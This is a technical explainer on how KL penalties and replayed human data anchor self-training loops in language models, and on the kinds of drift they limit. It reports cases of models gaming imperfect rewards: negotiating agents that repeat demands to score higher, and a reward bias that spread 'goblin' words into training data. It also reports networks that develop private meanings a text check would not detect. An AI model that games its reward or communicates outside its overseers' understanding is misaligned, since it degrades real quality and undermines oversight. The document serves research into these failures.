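# Anchoring self-training with reference-model penalties and replayed human-written data

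## Self-training loops and the ways they drift

Developers first train a language model to imitate human writing by predicting the next word in a very large collection of documents, then usually train it on example answers. After both stages, its output is still fairly close to what a person might have written. In a self-training loop, the model then generates answers to a set of prompts, some procedure scores or selects among them, and the developers train the model on the result. The updated model generates the next batch.

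Loops like this have driven much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning and programming, partly because nobody has to write a solution to every problem. They also let the model drift away from the human-written data it started from. Developers limit this drift by anchoring the model. They penalise it for diverging from an earlier version of itself, mix text from the first stage of training (pretraining) into later stages, or keep training it on human demonstrations.

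### One round of the loop

The model being trained is usually called the policy, written π. For a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. In most systems the policy has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses. Each round begins with the policy sampling several responses to each prompt. A scorer then gives each response a number, called the reward.

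The reward can come from a learned reward model, which is a second network trained on people's judgements to predict which response a person would prefer. It can also come from a verifier, a program that checks something definite, such as whether the final answer matches the known one. Where no answer key exists, the loop can treat the most common answer among the samples as correct, or the model can grade its own responses. Some loops also generate the questions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which one copy of a model, the challenger, earns the most reward for questions that another copy, the solver, gets right about half the time.

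The update then raises the probability of high-reward responses and lowers that of the rest. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each response only with the others for the same prompt, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the policy answers a problem eight times, five times with 12 and three times with 15, and the scorer gives 1 to answers that match the majority and 0 to the rest. The average reward is 0.625, so each "12" gets about +0.77 and each "15" about −1.29, and the update shifts probability from 15 to 12. If 15 was correct, the update has made the policy more likely to answer wrongly. In the next round it may answer 12 six times out of eight, and the wrong answer will win the vote by a wider margin.

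Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on 500 competition problems with a majority-vote method called TTRL, and looked at the problems where the majority was wrong. At training step 40, 45.1% of those problems still had at least one sampled response with the correct answer, which could have overturned the wrong consensus. By step 105, the figure had fallen to 38.3%.

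A verifier with a real answer key prevents this kind of drift in final answers, but it doesn't check the rest of the response. A correct answer that follows garbled or mistaken reasoning therefore earns full reward, and any oddities in that reasoning carry over into the next round of training.

Something similar has happened in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces why its models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The company had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality using a reward that tended to score responses with creature words above responses to the same problem without them, a pattern it later found in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The model began using these words more often, even without the Nerdy prompt. Some model-generated samples then went into supervised fine-tuning data, and a search of the data for GPT-5.5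 found many mentions of goblins. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although this verbal tic was fairly harmless, a factual error that a reward happened to favour could spread the same way.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To say how far a policy has drifted one needs a starting point and a measure. The starting point is a reference model, π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

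$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average, over responses the policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

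Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training, the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.51, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. If the policy drops the second answer altogether, the divergence is 0.69 with the policy first in the formula and infinite with the reference model first. Real prompts have far too many possible responses to sum over, so training programs estimate the divergence from samples.

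The most common anchor subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, multiplied by the KL coefficient, β. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model.

### Negotiating agents that left English behind

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), from Facebook's AI laboratory, describes an early and unusually clear case of drift. The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people bargained over a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private point values for the items, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. A network trained only to imitate these dialogues wrote fluent English but compromised too readily, so the researchers had agents practise against each other, with the points from each deal as the reward.

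When the researchers updated both agents, the conversation moved away from human language. Facebook's plain-language account, *Deal or no deal*, describes the agents as developing their own language for negotiating. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log takes its title from one example, *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*. Two agents that change together need only understand each other, and Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, is quoted in The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* as saying, "There was no reward to sticking to English language."

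To limit the drift, Lewis and colleagues froze one of the two agents after training it only to imitate people, so the learning agent had to stay intelligible to it. They also followed every four reinforcement learning updates with one supervised update on a small batch of human dialogues. This kept the drift small. The model's perplexity on human-written text, which measures how badly it predicts that text, rose from 5.47 to 5.86.

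Interleaving supervised updates only partly fixed the problem. A follow-up paper, *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017), split the agent into a part that chose what to say and a part that put it into words, and applied reinforcement learning only to the first. Agents trained this way repeated a message word for word in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for agents trained with interleaved supervised updates and reinforcement learning on the whole network. Repeating a demand until the other side gives in is good English, and a supervised update on human dialogues evidently does little to discourage it.

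### Four kinds of drift

Those repeated demands are an example of *reward over-optimisation*, in which the score on an imperfect reward rises while true quality falls. Reinforcement learning raised the negotiator's average score against the frozen imitator from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, but its average against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3. The deals people accepted were slightly better for the agent than before, but the share of dialogues ending in agreement dropped from 76.5% to 67.3%. This was because people walked away from a partner that wouldn't compromise, while the simulated partner rarely walked away. Adding a planning step that simulated the rest of the conversation raised the score against the imitator to 8.3 and lowered agreement with people to 57.2%.

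*Forgetting* is the loss of abilities that the model had before the current training. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, give an extreme example. Their speaker network saw two cartoon scenes and had to describe one of them so that a listener network could pick it out. The speaker first learned to write captions from human examples, then trained on a reward for being understood by a listener that was learning alongside it. Without any constraint, it lost the ability to write captions. A typical message read "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated many times, and the overlap between its three-word sequences and those in the human captions fell from 0.30 to 0.00. Meanwhile, the listener's success rate rose from 77% to 82%.

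*Language drift* occurs when wording or word meanings move away from human usage. The camping speaker's drift is crude enough for anyone to notice, but Lazaridou and colleagues also found subtler forms. One speaker came to use "tree" for the ground in otherwise grammatical sentences. Another, which could only choose among human-written captions for the target picture, chose "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A human listener could only guess which picture was meant, but the listener network picked correctly, presumably because the two networks had developed a private extra meaning, such as a yellow hat or a darker image. The researchers call this pragmatic drift, and they measured it by comparing human listeners with the network listener as the reward trained more of the two networks. People did better than the network listener by 4 percentage points when only the caption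 chooser was learning, but worse by 8 when the visual systems of both agents were learning too. Every sentence was still fluent, accurate and human-written, so a check on the text alone would have found nothing wrong.

Reasoning models now show language drift in the working they write out before an answer. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small models on school arithmetic problems, using either SFT or reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward (one computed by an automatic check). They then had other models guess the final answer from the first part of the working. The Llama and Gemma models' working was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after SFT. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn when to stop writing. Sullivan and Koller suggest that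 drift comes with the discovery of new behaviour. The results fit this explanation, but three models and one dataset are limited evidence for it.

*Diversity loss* is a narrowing of the range of outputs. In mathematics, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, majority-vote training raised pass@1 from 67.4% to 79.3% but lowered pass@16 from 89.6% to 83.2%. The model became more reliable on a single try but lost solutions that it used to find occasionally. They reversed the loss without any human data by rewarding responses more highly when their reasoning differed from that of others with the same voting status. This raised pass@16 to 93.8%, with pass@1 at 79.8%.

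Variety can also shrink when training uses no reward. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses simple models trained repeatedly on generated text. A word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M generated words with probability (1 − p)^M. A word that occurs once in 100,000 words therefore has about a 30% chance of being missing from a batch of 120,000. The word's expected frequency doesn't change from round to round, but if generated text replaces the whole corpus, a word missing from one round never returns. Over many rounds, this is one route to model collapse, the progressive loss of quality and variety in models trained on model-generated data.

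The four kinds overlap, and the camping speaker arguably shows all of them at once.

### Some drift is the point

A policy has to move away from its starting distribution to learn anything. The imitation-trained negotiator gave in too easily because it had learned to do so by predicting human dialogue, so it could improve only by departing from that dialogue. Lewis and colleagues make this point about their own perplexity figures, which could reflect different decisions about what to say as well as worse English. KL divergence doesn't distinguish improvement from deterioration either. In the two-answer example, the policy moves by 0.37 nats whether the answer it now favours is right or wrong.

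Sullivan and Koller argue that the conflict is unavoidable. They define language drift as KL(human language ‖ model) and prove that any fixed limit on it also limits the reward a policy can reach. This is less damning than it sounds because the divergence is infinite for any policy that rules out something a person might write, even if its prose is ordinary. The highest-reward policy does this by putting all its probability on one answer per prompt. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how much a given limit reduces reward, and they have not yet tested it by experiment. They also cite better practical evidence from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese in its working. A penalty for mixing made the text more readable but lowered performance.

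### Model anchors and data anchors

Self-training can be anchored to a model or to data. A model anchor is an already trained model, and a penalty discourages the policy from diverging from the anchor's probabilities. A data anchor is human-written text that the developers train on again during the loop. A model anchor can assign a probability to anything the policy generates, including responses to prompts that no person ever answered. A data anchor covers only the texts in the collection, but it contains what people wrote rather than a model's approximation of it.

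Lazaridou and colleagues tried both anchors on their picture game. The model anchor was a KL penalty toward the original captioning model. For the data anchor, they kept training on human captions alongside the reward, weighting the caption term at 0.1 or 1. The last column below measures fluency by the log probability of the messages under a separate language model; values nearer zero mean more ordinary English.

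| Speaker | Success with co-trained listener | Success with people | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only, no reward | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Reward, no anchor | 82% | 62% | −442.0 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
| Reward with captions, weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% | −18.1 |
| Reward with captions, weight 1 | 90% | 69% | −10.7 |
| Frozen captioner, reward trains only the choice among its samples | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |

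Both anchors restored most of the fluency, but neither brought the success rate with people back to the 78% achieved by the speaker trained without a reward. Part of the problem was the reward, because the listener was drifting along with the speaker. With a fixed listener grounded in human captions, the KL-penalised speaker reached 75% with people. The best result came from freezing the captioner and using the reward to choose among 20 of its samples. This works only if the samples already include a good message, which the researchers doubt would hold for a general-purpose language model.

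Data anchors can be small. Yu and colleagues gave their challenger a few examples from a pool of human data to imitate when writing questions, and mixed the same pool into the solver's training. With about 11,600 examples, 5% of the source dataset, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 over nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for a similar loop with no human examples and 49.9 before any self-training. The method also selected questions of medium difficulty, so the gain can't be attributed to the human examples alone.

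A reference model is only as grounded in human writing as its training data. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained text from earlier models, including their mentions of goblins, and a KL penalty toward a model fine-tuned on such data would treat those mentions as normal English. Sullivan and Koller faced this problem when they needed a stand-in for human language. They averaged over three chat models, conceding that each had drifted by an unknown amount but reasoning that the three were unlikely to have drifted to the same place. That assumption is reasonable, but it is weaker if the models learned from overlapping collections of web text. Using the data directly doesn't always solve the problem either. The examples that Yu and colleagues call human come from WebInstruct, a dataset mined from the web, and Riis points out that the public text record increasingly includes the output of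 earlier models.

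## How a KL penalty toward a reference model works

The idea of penalising a model for diverging from an earlier version of itself predates large language models. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trace it to control theory and credit a 2017 paper by Natasha Jaques and colleagues with first applying it to models that generate sequences, so that training on a task reward would not erase what the model had learned from data. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, then used the penalty when training GPT-2 with a reward model, which they had trained on people's choices between story continuations and between article summaries.

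Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some variety in the policy's outputs and to keep the policy close to the kind of text they had trained the reward model on. For the stories, it was also part of the task, because people judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt x, training maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

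$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Without the second term, the best policy always gives the single highest-reward response, or chooses among several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because the collapsed policy is optimal.

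With the penalty, the optimum has a simple closed form. Both terms of J are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit into one sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities in the denominator don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

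$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z depends on the reference model and the rewards but not on the policy, so the policy can raise J only by moving closer to π*, and J peaks when the two are equal. The best policy is the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same result for the whole trajectory of a multi-step agent.

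The optimal policy therefore changes the odds between two responses only if their rewards differ. If ten correct proofs all earn a reward of 1, the optimal policy produces them in the same proportions as the reference model did. Only the ratio of reward to β matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by normalising their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's outputs.

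### An example with two answers

Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. The odds of B start at 1 to 9, and the optimal policy multiplies them by exp(1/β).

| β | Factor on the odds of B | Optimal probability of B | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
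| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

Because the factor is exponential, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.1 changes B from slightly less likely than A to almost certain. At β = 0.1, a policy that always answers B gains 0.9 in reward over the reference model's average and loses only 0.23 to the penalty, since its KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

The penalty limits the effect of a bias in the reward but doesn't remove it, and even a small bias can have a large effect. If a reward model scored answers that mention a goblin 0.1 higher than otherwise identical answers, then at β = 0.05 the optimal policy would have 7.4 times the reference model's odds of mentioning one.

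Rarer answers need more reward or a smaller β to become likely. If the reference model gave B with a probability of one in a million, B's optimal probability would be about 2% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05. If the reference probability were zero, B's optimal probability would also be zero, because any policy that gives B even occasionally has an infinite KL divergence, which no finite reward can offset.

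Language models normally assign every possible token (a word or part of a word) at least a tiny probability. But the policy learns only from responses it samples, and it will probably never sample an answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance. This helps the anchor keep out text that the reference model would hardly ever write. It also limits what the policy can learn, which is one reason some developers of reasoning models update the reference during training or drop it.

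Training doesn't necessarily reach the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues checked this using a reward they knew exactly, a classifier's score for positive sentiment. They estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(reward/β). After training on two million continuations, their policy still got noticeably less reward than the optimal policy at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

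### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues observe that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes's rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(reward) is that probability, and π* is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Reinforcement learning with the penalty amounts to variational inference, which fits a network to a posterior too complicated to calculate directly.

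On this reading, β sets how much weight the policy gives the evidence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update, while a very weak one corresponds to treating the evidence as nearly certain.

The Bayesian reading also helps interpret a KL divergence measured in nats. If the evidence rules out some responses and leaves the others in their old proportions, the KL divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the share that remains. A policy 6 nats from its reference has moved as far as one that keeps only 1 in 400 of the reference model's responses, and at 10 nats the share is 1 in 22,000. This helps explain why Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum by reweighting samples only at small divergences, since at larger ones too few samples carried most of the weight.

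Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit as separating the question of what distribution the developers want from the question of how to reach it. Fine-tuning is one way to reach it, but sampling from the reference model and discarding unacceptable texts can also do so, without changing any weights. The distinction also helps diagnose drift, since a policy can go wrong either because training didn't reach the target distribution or because the reward defined the wrong target. The KL penalty keeps a wrong target near the reference model but doesn't otherwise correct it.

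Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that the method succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. Their evidence is that reward maximisation without a penalty had produced degenerate text on many tasks, while methods that minimise a divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning worked about as well. This argument has only partly held up. Nathan Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* shows a 7-billion-parameter model training on a verifiable reward with β set to zero. The reward climbs, while the KL divergence rises and then fluctuates, and Lambert calls the curves healthy. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. Their view also doesn't explain why, in experiments at Anthropic, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root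 of the KL divergence.

### How direct preference optimisation builds in the penalty

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on pairs of responses that people have compared, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It still contains the KL penalty, because its derivation starts from the closed-form optimum. Solving that formula for the reward gives

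$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z$$

So the policy itself implies a reward, which is β times the log-ratio of its probability to the reference model's, plus a constant for each prompt. Reward models usually assume that the probability of a person preferring one response to another is σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that comparisons of this kind can reveal only differences between rewards. That is convenient here, because ln Z is the same for both responses and cancels. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, give the resulting loss for a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r:

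$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

In the two-answer example with β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives B with probability 0.45 and A with probability 0.55. The log-ratios are 1.51 for B and −0.49 for A, a difference of 2.00. Multiplying that difference by β recovers the original reward gap of 1. Under the preference model, a gap of 1 means people would choose B over A about 73% of the time.

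DPO usually applies the same β to every pair throughout training. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, instead set β separately for each preference pair, and report better results on chatbot benchmarks than DPO and several variants. Another limitation is that the DPO loss measures log-ratios only on the stored pairs. If the policy starts to favour a response that appears in none of them, the loss doesn't measure that directly, whereas a penalty computed on the policy's own samples would.

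### The two directions of KL divergence

The two directions of KL divergence limit different kinds of drift. The usual penalty, D_KL(π‖π_ref), averages over what the policy writes, and most papers call it the *reverse* KL. The *forward* KL, D_KL(π_ref‖π), averages over what the reference model writes. (Some authors swap the two names.)

The reverse KL penalises outputs to which the reference model assigns low probability. A caption that keeps repeating "camping" would incur a large penalty, because a model of human captions assigns it almost none. But if the policy stops giving a response that the reference model often gave, that response drops out of the average. The forward KL, by contrast, grows without limit as the policy's probability for any of the reference model's responses approaches zero, and it has no term for responses that the reference model never gives.

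With the forward KL as the penalty, the optimum has a different form. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give it as

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-answer example, the two penalties lead to these probabilities for B:

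| β | Reverse KL (policy first) | Forward KL (reference first) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.91 |

At β = 0.1, A almost disappears under the reverse KL, but the model still gives it 9% of the time under the forward KL. Suppose there is also an answer C, with a reward of 2, that the reference model never gives. At β = 0.5, C's optimal probability is exactly zero with the reverse KL and 0.725 with the forward KL. The reverse KL therefore rules out answers the reference model never gives but allows old behaviour to be lost, while the forward KL does roughly the opposite. In principle, the reverse KL seems better for limiting language drift, and the forward KL for limiting diversity loss and forgetting.

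GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), cited by Shah and colleagues, found that the range of answers a model retains depends mainly on β and on how the rewards compare with the reference probabilities, and less on the direction of the KL. Researchers often call the reverse KL mode-seeking and the forward KL mass-covering, but these labels can mislead. In the table, a reverse KL penalty at β = 1 leaves A with 77% of the probability, which is far from a collapse onto one answer.

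Supervised training on a fixed set of texts also minimises a forward KL, since Lambert shows that the usual next-token loss equals the forward KL from the distribution of the texts to the policy, up to a constant. A data anchor therefore penalises the policy for giving low probability to text that people write, while the standard model anchor penalises it for producing text that is unlikely under the reference model.

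### From log-ratios to a penalty

Training programs estimate the KL divergence from the responses that the policy has just sampled. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. The log-ratio for the whole response is therefore a sum of per-token log-ratios:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{t} \ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

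To compute the penalty, the program runs the finished response through the policy and the reference model, subtracts the reference model's log probability for each token from the policy's, and adds up the differences. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gave it 0.25, that token contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. A token contributes a negative amount if the reference model gave it a higher probability than the policy did.

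The program can then use the estimate in two ways. It can subtract the estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, so that reinforcement learning makes responses with large log-ratios less likely. Or it can add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it directly with respect to the model's parameters, a method that group relative policy optimisation made popular.

There is also a choice of estimator. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared three in a widely used blog post. They are usually known as k1, k2 and k3, and each is a function of the policy's probability and the reference model's probability for a sampled token. The table shows what happens when the reference model still gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy has moved to 0.5 for each. The true KL divergence is 0.51, and its true gradient is 0.55. (The gradient here is the rate at which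 the divergence increases as the log-odds of B increase.)

| Estimator | Formula | When the sample is A | When the sample is B | Average | Average gradient if differentiated in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | ln(π/π_ref) | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 0 |
| k2 | ½ (ln(π/π_ref))² | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| k3 | π_ref/π − 1 + ln(π/π_ref) | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Both k1 and k3 have the right value on average. Developers often prefer k3 because it is never negative and varies less between samples. However, only k2 has the right gradient, even though its value is wrong on average.

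### Why the right value can have the wrong gradient

The KL divergence depends on the policy in two ways. The policy determines the log-ratio for each response, and it also determines how often each response comes up. Automatic differentiation of an estimate captures the first effect but not the second, because it treats the samples as fixed. As Tang and Munos put it in mathematical terms, the full gradient is a sum of two parts:

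$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \hat{k}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat{k}\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)\big]$$

where k̂ is an estimator with the right average value. Putting k̂ in the loss gives the first part, and putting it in the reward gives the second.

For k1, the first part always averages to zero. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising some lowers others, and the changes in log probability cancel when weighted by how often each response occurs. The whole gradient is in the second part, so k1 works correctly in the reward, but in the loss it adds only random noise and no penalty.

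For k3, the first part is the gradient of the forward KL. A developer who puts k3 in the loss to minimise the reverse KL therefore minimises something close to the forward KL instead. The match isn't exact for whole responses, because the tokens before each point still come from the policy, not the reference model. In experiments with 100 possible outputs, Tang and Munos confirmed that training with k3 in the loss converged to the forward-KL optimum instead of the intended one. They call this a bug and note that the regularising effect comes accidentally from a term Schulman added only to reduce noise.

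Subtracting k3 from the reward can push the policy further from the reference model. Suppose the policy has moved so far that it gives B 99% of the time. On an occasional sample of A, k3 is 84.5, compared with 1.4 on B, so the penalty is far heavier on A, the reference model's most likely answer. In the same situation, k1 is −4.5 on A and 2.3 on B, so subtracting it correctly rewards a return to A.

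Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. They tried values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero, plus noise | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
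| k3 in the loss | Close to that of the forward KL | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward performed better than k3 in the loss at β = 0.05. Qwen scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues conclude that developers should use a version with the correct gradient by default.

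However, this comparison held β constant, and the same β keeps the policy closer to the reference model under some divergences than under others. Shah and colleagues also found that lower values of β gave higher scores, and in a further experiment on predicting the behaviour of code, using no penalty gave the best result. Part of k1's advantage may therefore come from constraining the policy less. Tang and Munos's results also suggest this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on similar problems and plotted training reward against the KL divergence actually reached. Compared this way, the correct gradient and k3 in the loss performed about equally well.

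Their explanation is that the two directions of KL nearly agree while the policy is still close to the reference model. To test a larger gap, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence alone. With k3 in the loss, the model made little progress. The correct token-by-token gradient did better, and versions that also accounted for how each token affects the divergence at later tokens did best. So the choice of estimator probably matters most in long runs where the policy moves far from the reference, which are also the runs where an anchor is most needed.

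Two papers from early 2026, *EMA Policy Gradient* and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, reach the same conclusions about the gradients of k1, k2 and k3. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* combines two of them into "k3+", which has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2. Even k3+ is correct only if the responses come from the current policy. Large training runs often save time by generating responses with a slightly outdated copy of the policy, which biases all of these estimators. The penalty can still help. When Shah and colleagues trained a small model on outdated responses, either of the two stable versions prevented instability that appeared without any penalty.

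Bugs like this are easy to miss because the logged KL value can be correct while the penalty does nothing. Sometimes, though, the problem is visible in the log. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) shows a run with k1 in the loss where the estimated KL fell well below zero, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, while the gradients grew out of control.

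Some training programs also clip each response's log-ratio to a range from −τ to τ, so that one extreme sample can't dominate an update. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that this reduces sampling error, since their bound on that error grows in proportion to 1 + 2βτ. But clipping also changes the objective, and using more prompts and responses doesn't remove that mismatch. This matters for anchoring because the penalty stops growing once a log-ratio exceeds τ, so a response that is already far from the reference model can move further away without increasing the penalty.

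### Adjusting β to reach a target divergence

A fixed β doesn't fix how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each step:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{target}}{\mathrm{target}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

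β rises when the policy's divergence from the reference model is above the target, which pulls the policy back, and falls when the divergence is below it. Clipping limits each change to 2%. For example, if the target is 6 nats and the current divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5. Clipping reduces this to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. Doubling β would take about 35 such steps.

The researchers set the target at 6 nats for vividly descriptive continuations and 10 for cheerful ones. Both kinds were only 24 tokens long, so a policy at 10 nats had moved quite far per token. For summaries, they used a fixed β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

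A KL target makes runs comparable and gives developers direct control over total drift. It doesn't control which kinds of drift make up that total, and it will weaken the penalty when the policy settles below the target, even if there is a good reason for the lower drift. According to Lambert, developers have mostly returned to a small fixed β or, for many reasoning models, no penalty. The current version of Open Instruct, a widely used open-source training program, uses a fixed β of 0.05 by default.

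### The cost of running the reference model

The penalty requires a second copy of the model. Huang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback typically keeps three or four models in GPU memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and often a value network, which predicts future reward to make the updates less noisy. When they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs, they had to move the reference and reward models to ordinary computer memory. The weights of a reference model that size take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The policy needs several times as much, because training also stores gradients and running averages for each parameter.

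The reference model makes one extra pass over every sampled response. This takes much less time than generating the response, since the reference model can process all the tokens at once, while the policy generates them one by one. DPO can avoid this extra pass during training because its responses don't change, so a developer can calculate the reference model's log probabilities once and store them.

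Both models also have to give reproducible probabilities. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, a common technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it makes a model assign different probabilities to the same text on each pass. The log-ratios would then include random differences unrelated to drift.

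## How far a KL penalty prevents exploitation of the reward

A reward model's score is only a proxy for quality, so a policy that learns to score higher may write responses the reward model overrates. The KL penalty should limit this by keeping the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a simulated judge

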